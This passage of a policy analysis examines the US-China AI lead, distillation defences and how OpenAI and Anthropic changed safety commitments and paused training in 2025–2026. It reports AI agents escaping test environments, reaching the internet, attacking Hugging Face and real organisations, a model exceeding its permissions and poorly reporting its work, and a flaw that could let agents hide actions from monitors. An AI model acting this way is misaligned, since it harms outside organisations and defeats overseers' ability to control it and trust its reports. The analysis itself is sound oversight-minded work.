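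Slower development also reduces the internal danger, but it leaves the leader without hidden progress to fall back on. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research would use up a good part of the American lead, but not all of it. Capability rises with each doubling of computing power, so by the rule above, American labs that gave up half of theirs would lose only 3.25 months of their 13-month lead.

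If the leading labs stopped improving their models, followers that kept up their present speed would catch up in 6.5 months. If the followers needed new American models to keep up that speed, they could slow by as much as half and take up to 13 months. In the extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gained by slowing down as long as this slowed the follower by more than 10%. A slowdown of half would be well above that threshold, but IFP's figures describe Chinese labs as a group. The leader's nearest rival is usually another closed American lab, which may depend on the leader much less.

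The leader would be worse off if followers became more inventive. Hindustan Times notes that much of China's progress is home-grown, and that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, labs with few chips can run fewer experiments, so they are unlikely to discover better methods faster than labs with many. But ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models while it becomes self-sufficient. A long American slowdown would give other followers a reason to do the same.

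Theft could immediately undo the benefit of delaying a release. Spies could still steal the unreleased model, giving a rival the progress the leader had kept hidden.

Followers could also get more chips. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy these chips legally, smuggle them or rent them in other countries. IFP estimates that if Chinese companies quadrupled their computing power while American labs added none, they would gain another 6.5 months. Recently, though, chips have become harder to get. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the US government has restricted rentals and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases because it can't get enough chips.

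### Defences against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to catch attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that the model refuses. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. OpenAI reports that testers acting as attackers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

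If distillation stopped completely and nothing else changed, IFP's estimate implies that the lead would double to 13 months. Anthropic considers a lead of 12 to 24 months possible, and the low end of that range is close to IFP's figure, though Anthropic's range also depends on tighter chip controls. If each doubling of American labs' advantage in computing power adds 3.25 months to their lead, they would need about 170 times as much computing power as Chinese labs to reach 24 months. Anthropic may not accept that constant rate, because it expects a lead in computing power to compound as models help to build their successors.

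Cutting the data that followers collect by 90% makes distillation less useful, but by less than 90%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, or about 36 million a month. If 1–10% of that volume still gets through, they could collect 800,000 messages, the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, in about a week to a little over two months. Followers need far more data than that to match a frontier model, and many messages would make poor training material, but a selective follower might still learn a good deal.

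Followers can also get around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning protects programming ability even less, because customers have to see the code and most of the steps a model takes on their computers. A follower can run the code to check whether it works.

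Outsiders can't easily check the labs' figures. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so its count would also fall if distillers got better at hiding. OpenAI's result comes from its own testers and covers only hidden reasoning, not everything a follower could learn from. Both companies gain commercially if governments treat distillation as a threat. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American labs are attacking a widely accepted technique as theft, though a Chinese university is not a neutral judge. In Anthropic's favour, the measures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests they are not just for appearances. The company also expects attackers to find ways round them.

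Independent measurements of the lag would be better evidence, but they will take time to show an effect and may not reveal its cause. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that Chinese labs' lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. These labs lost rented chips and easy access to American models at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which loss had slowed them. Comparing ByteDance with companies that had relied heavily on distillation might help, because better defences against distillation should slow those companies more.

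Perfect defences against copying would help the leader less if it delayed its releases. Followers that can't copy don't slow down when the leader delays, so each month of delay shortens its lead in public models by a month. With no delay, perfect defences would raise that lead from 6.5 months to 13. With a six-month delay, they would raise it from 6.5 months to only 7, and with a nine-month delay, the lead would be 4 months with or without them.

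## What leading labs did as open followers drew closer, 2025–2026

If a close open follower makes a leading lab careless, the effect should be easiest to see soon after a strong open release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In the months around these releases, the leading labs rushed some products and weakened some promises, but they also held back models and stopped training to repair faults.

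### OpenAI's response to R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive in a post on X and promised much better models. He also said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually explicit admission from a leading lab that an open follower had caused it to speed up its releases.

It is harder to say which releases Altman moved. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, but he had said in December that it would come out around then. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published the tool's system card, which describes a product's risks and how the developer tested for them, on 25 February. For those three weeks outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had tested the tool less, though the delay doesn't prove that it had.

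R1 also made OpenAI reconsider open weights. Altman told Reddit users that the company would still build better models but with a smaller lead than in earlier years, and that it needed a different approach to open source. OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model that July, then postponed it for more safety tests because, Altman said, nobody can take weights back once they are out. The model, gpt-oss, appeared in August. Moonshot had published a strong open model, Kimi K2, in the same week as the postponement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. Either way, OpenAI accepted a delay of several weeks while facing direct competition from open models.

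### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay competitive. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

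OpenAI was automating more of its tests at the time, so a shorter review could in principle cover as much as a longer one. The comparison with GPT-4 also makes it hard to blame open followers for the shorter review. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had no close rival, open or closed. By April 2025 Anthropic and Google had competitive closed models, which would have put pressure on OpenAI even if DeepSeek had published nothing.

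A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI issued a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", the company may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI would first have to do four things:

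- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. It fits the intensifying prediction almost exactly, since it makes a rival's carelessness a reason for the leader to take less care.

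The clause covers both open and closed rivals, but an open-weight release would satisfy it more easily. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a dangerous open model would almost always lack "comparable safeguards". OpenAI could also argue that loosening its own filters adds little risk if people can already download a model with the same ability. Like the futility argument, this one applies to filters on dangerous requests, not to precautions against OpenAI's own agents escaping from a test.

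An open follower would also have to be capable enough to trigger the clause. If the best open models are months behind in a dangerous skill, OpenAI will usually have to choose safeguards for that skill before any open model has it. The clause would then let OpenAI relax safeguards it already has, but not skip safeguards for a new skill. A closed rival that is only weeks behind, or slightly ahead, could affect OpenAI's decision about a new model much sooner.

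### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In early versions, Anthropic promised to pause training and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with one that depends on its competitors.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The policy counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic would wait until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a "significant lead". The policy defines neither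 "soon" nor "significant".

The appendix contains two more promises. The last column of the table covers an open-weight competitor that has reached the same level, a case Anthropic doesn't discuss.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | If an open-weight competitor has such a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | The promise lapses |
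| All competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | The promise probably lapses, because anyone can remove the safeguards |
| A competitor has a better protection at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | No change |

Any competitor that drew level with Anthropic, closed or open, would end the first promise to delay. The second would stay in force if that competitor were closed and careful. But an open-weight lab, however responsible its managers, would find it very hard to show that nobody could misuse its model, so by drawing level it could release Anthropic from both promises.

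This case is still hypothetical. When Anthropic adopted the policy, its closest competitors were other American companies with closed models, so whether it had a significant lead would normally depend on them.

### Who prompted the change?

The main argument in Anthropic's new policy is that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that politicians had become less interested in regulating safety, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

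None of these statements specifies whether the competitors are open or closed. The closest is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, writes that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. He declines to name them, and the description would fit several Chinese open-weight labs, but also Meta or xAI.

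The dates suggest that open followers were not the original cause. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy always had an escape clause. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up recklessly. The second version, published in October 2024, three months before R1, extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 revision about a year beforehand, roughly when R1 was released, but he had also just joined Anthropic full-time to work on the policy.

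Karnofsky's account suggests a stronger reason to doubt that open followers were decisive. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by giving security so much priority that it had the same effect. A pause of several years would have erased even a one-year lead, so closer followers made the old policy only slightly harder to keep.

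He also argues that the old promise damaged the testing it was supposed to support. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, removing the automatic pause might make its risk assessments more honest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees a greater loss, because Anthropic can now release a model whenever it judges, by its own arguments, that the benefits exceed the risks.

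Williams and Freund point out that the revision did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic used to start from demanding future requirements and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. This does weaken what Anthropic promised, but Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

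Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, keeps the condition about a significant lead. Since April, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had briefly paused some of their training, though they were responding more to accidents than to policies.

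### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. The policy resembles early access for defenders in Commey's model.

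Anthropic expected other developers to match the model before long, including some that might be less careful with it, and it treated this as a reason to give defenders a head start. A leader that thought only about profit might have rushed to sell the model before rivals caught up, and one that believed its caution was futile might have released it because somebody else soon would. If nobody else had been likely to build such a model, Anthropic could have kept it private and defenders would have had less need to hurry.

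Mythos Preview's head start over open models probably lasted several months. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 put it about six months behind the frontier in hacking in July, which suggests it was roughly level with the frontier of January, before Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch measured a lag of six to seven months, which would put the best open model near the frontier of March or April. These estimates are too rough to show when an open model first matched Mythos Preview, or whether one had done so by October. A closed rival seems to have caught up faster, since OpenAI concluded in early August that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

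Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. This increased the benefit to defenders, but it also raised the number of people who could misuse the model or leak access to it.

This case is among the best evidence from these two years that a leader will use a lead to protect outsiders, although a restricted release, like a delayed one, is not pacing. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, and most of the benefit went to people who use the software that Glasswing's members repaired. But restricting access also helped Anthropic commercially by making the model harder to distil, bringing the company close to large customers and advertising the model's capabilities. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone.

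### The training pauses

In July 2026, the month Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to keep its safety standards ahead of the risks.

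OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not delay its next flagship's release for long.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new precautions significantly delayed frontier research, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity that OpenAI monitored. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the newly secured systems first, so some capability work had to wait. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million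 on computing just to investigate the attack.

Anthropic also slowed down that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, disclosed that the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models, too, had broken into real organisations during tests. Amodei later described a delay to Anthropic's next model. The company's new policy required such a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, and it could hardly have had that evidence with American rivals so close.

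OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It assigned teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

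Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs by 22 October.

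### How much of the lead did OpenAI use?

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the pauses had stopped all its progress, they would have used up about half of its seven-week lead over its nearest closed rivals in April, but less than a fifth of its 19-week lead over the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Some progress continued, so OpenAI lost less time than that. Closed rivals therefore gave OpenAI much more reason to keep the pauses short than open ones did.

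The pauses may have lasted only as long as the repairs took, so their length doesn't necessarily show how much safety work a lab with such a lead will tolerate. To tell, we would need to know whether OpenAI left work unfinished in order to resume training. In August it kept a significant number of activities on hold until it could move them to safer systems, which suggests that its managers didn't restart everything at once.

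The pauses are also a weak test of the wider argument, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to make these repairs. An agent that breaks out can damage OpenAI's systems, expose the company to lawsuits or wreck its reputation. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A stronger test would be a long pause to fix a danger that mainly threatened outsiders, at a time when customers were happy with the product.

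In another post about the pause, OpenAI promises to slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. Unlike the April 2025 clause, this promise has no exception for a careless rival. Kimi K3 was already public when OpenAI tightened its security, so a strong open model did not lead it to relax all its requirements. But OpenAI decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, and it could consider its competitors when it does.

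### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It dropped the plan in late September after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled tasks without permission, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

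OpenAI's situation was close to that of the hypothetical lab at the start of this report, whose model sometimes hides its mistakes. OpenAI had a closed rival near enough to threaten its lead, and it chose not to release the faulty model. Releasing it might also have been bad business, because customers would have disliked a model that exceeded its instructions and described its work badly. Another incident would have been especially embarrassing eight days after the September escape.

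OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Had it launched in October, customers would have had an improved Astra between two and a half and seven weeks sooner. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model Critical for hacking. It was also the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

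OpenAI withheld one model for safety reasons, then released a successor that was rated more dangerous in at least one category than any of its earlier public models. These decisions are consistent if OpenAI had fixed the fault and its new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's claims that the successor follows instructions more closely are about slides, documents and spreadsheets, not about whether the model stays within its permissions when it acts alone.

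At launch, OpenAI compared the new model with Anthropic's Fable, a closed model, and advertised a much lower cost. The comparison hints that OpenAI was competing with another closed lab, though open models may have helped make cost important. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, while OpenAI was raising money and had put off its own listing until the following year. The desire to impress investors may have influenced the launch date more than any open release did.

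### Could open weights explain these decisions?

The table sets the main decisions beside the reasons the labs gave and other plausible causes.

| Date | Decision | Lab's reason | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises to bring releases forward | A new competitor, DeepSeek | Releases already planned |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows for changes if a rival is careless | Changes in the frontier landscape | Closed rivals, commercial pressure |
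| February 2026 | Anthropic ties its promise to pause to a lead | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Requirements that no lead could cover, politics |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Defenders need time to repair software | Limited computing power, protection from distillation |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training twice | Escaped agents, a dangerous new model | Reputation, government scrutiny |
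| September 2026 | OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its permissions | Product quality, fear of another incident |

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, even though open followers were a few months behind, closed rivals were closer still, and President Trump, with China in mind, opposed slowing down. These pauses count against a simple version of the intensifying prediction, in which a short lead always makes labs cut corners. They were too short to test how the government would respond to a leader that gave up several months.

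This does little to support the relaxing prediction. If open models had made OpenAI's lead less valuable, it would have had less to lose by pausing, and Kimi K3 came out shortly before the August pause. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, and the company gave the attack as a reason for pausing. OpenAI's revenue after K3 would be better evidence than the order of events. If customers had left for the open model and OpenAI had then cut spending on its next flagship, we would have reason to think the relaxing effect had occurred.

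The labs slowed down most often because of a frightening event or a bad test result. No lab announced that its lead had grown large enough to allow more caution. This fits the suspicion that how careful a lab is depends more on its latest accident than on its lead over the nearest follower.

The public record probably makes the labs look more careful than they were. Companies announce pauses because these reassure governments and customers, but they have little reason to announce that they shortened a test. The reports of hurried testing in 2025 came from people who knew about it privately. A lab could publicly pause training for two weeks and then cut two weeks from later evaluations without anyone outside noticing.

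Altman's response to R1 is the clearest link between an open release and a leader's behaviour, because he named the competitor and said that OpenAI would hurry. It supports the intensifying prediction, but only on product timing. We don't know whether OpenAI removed any tests to keep that promise.
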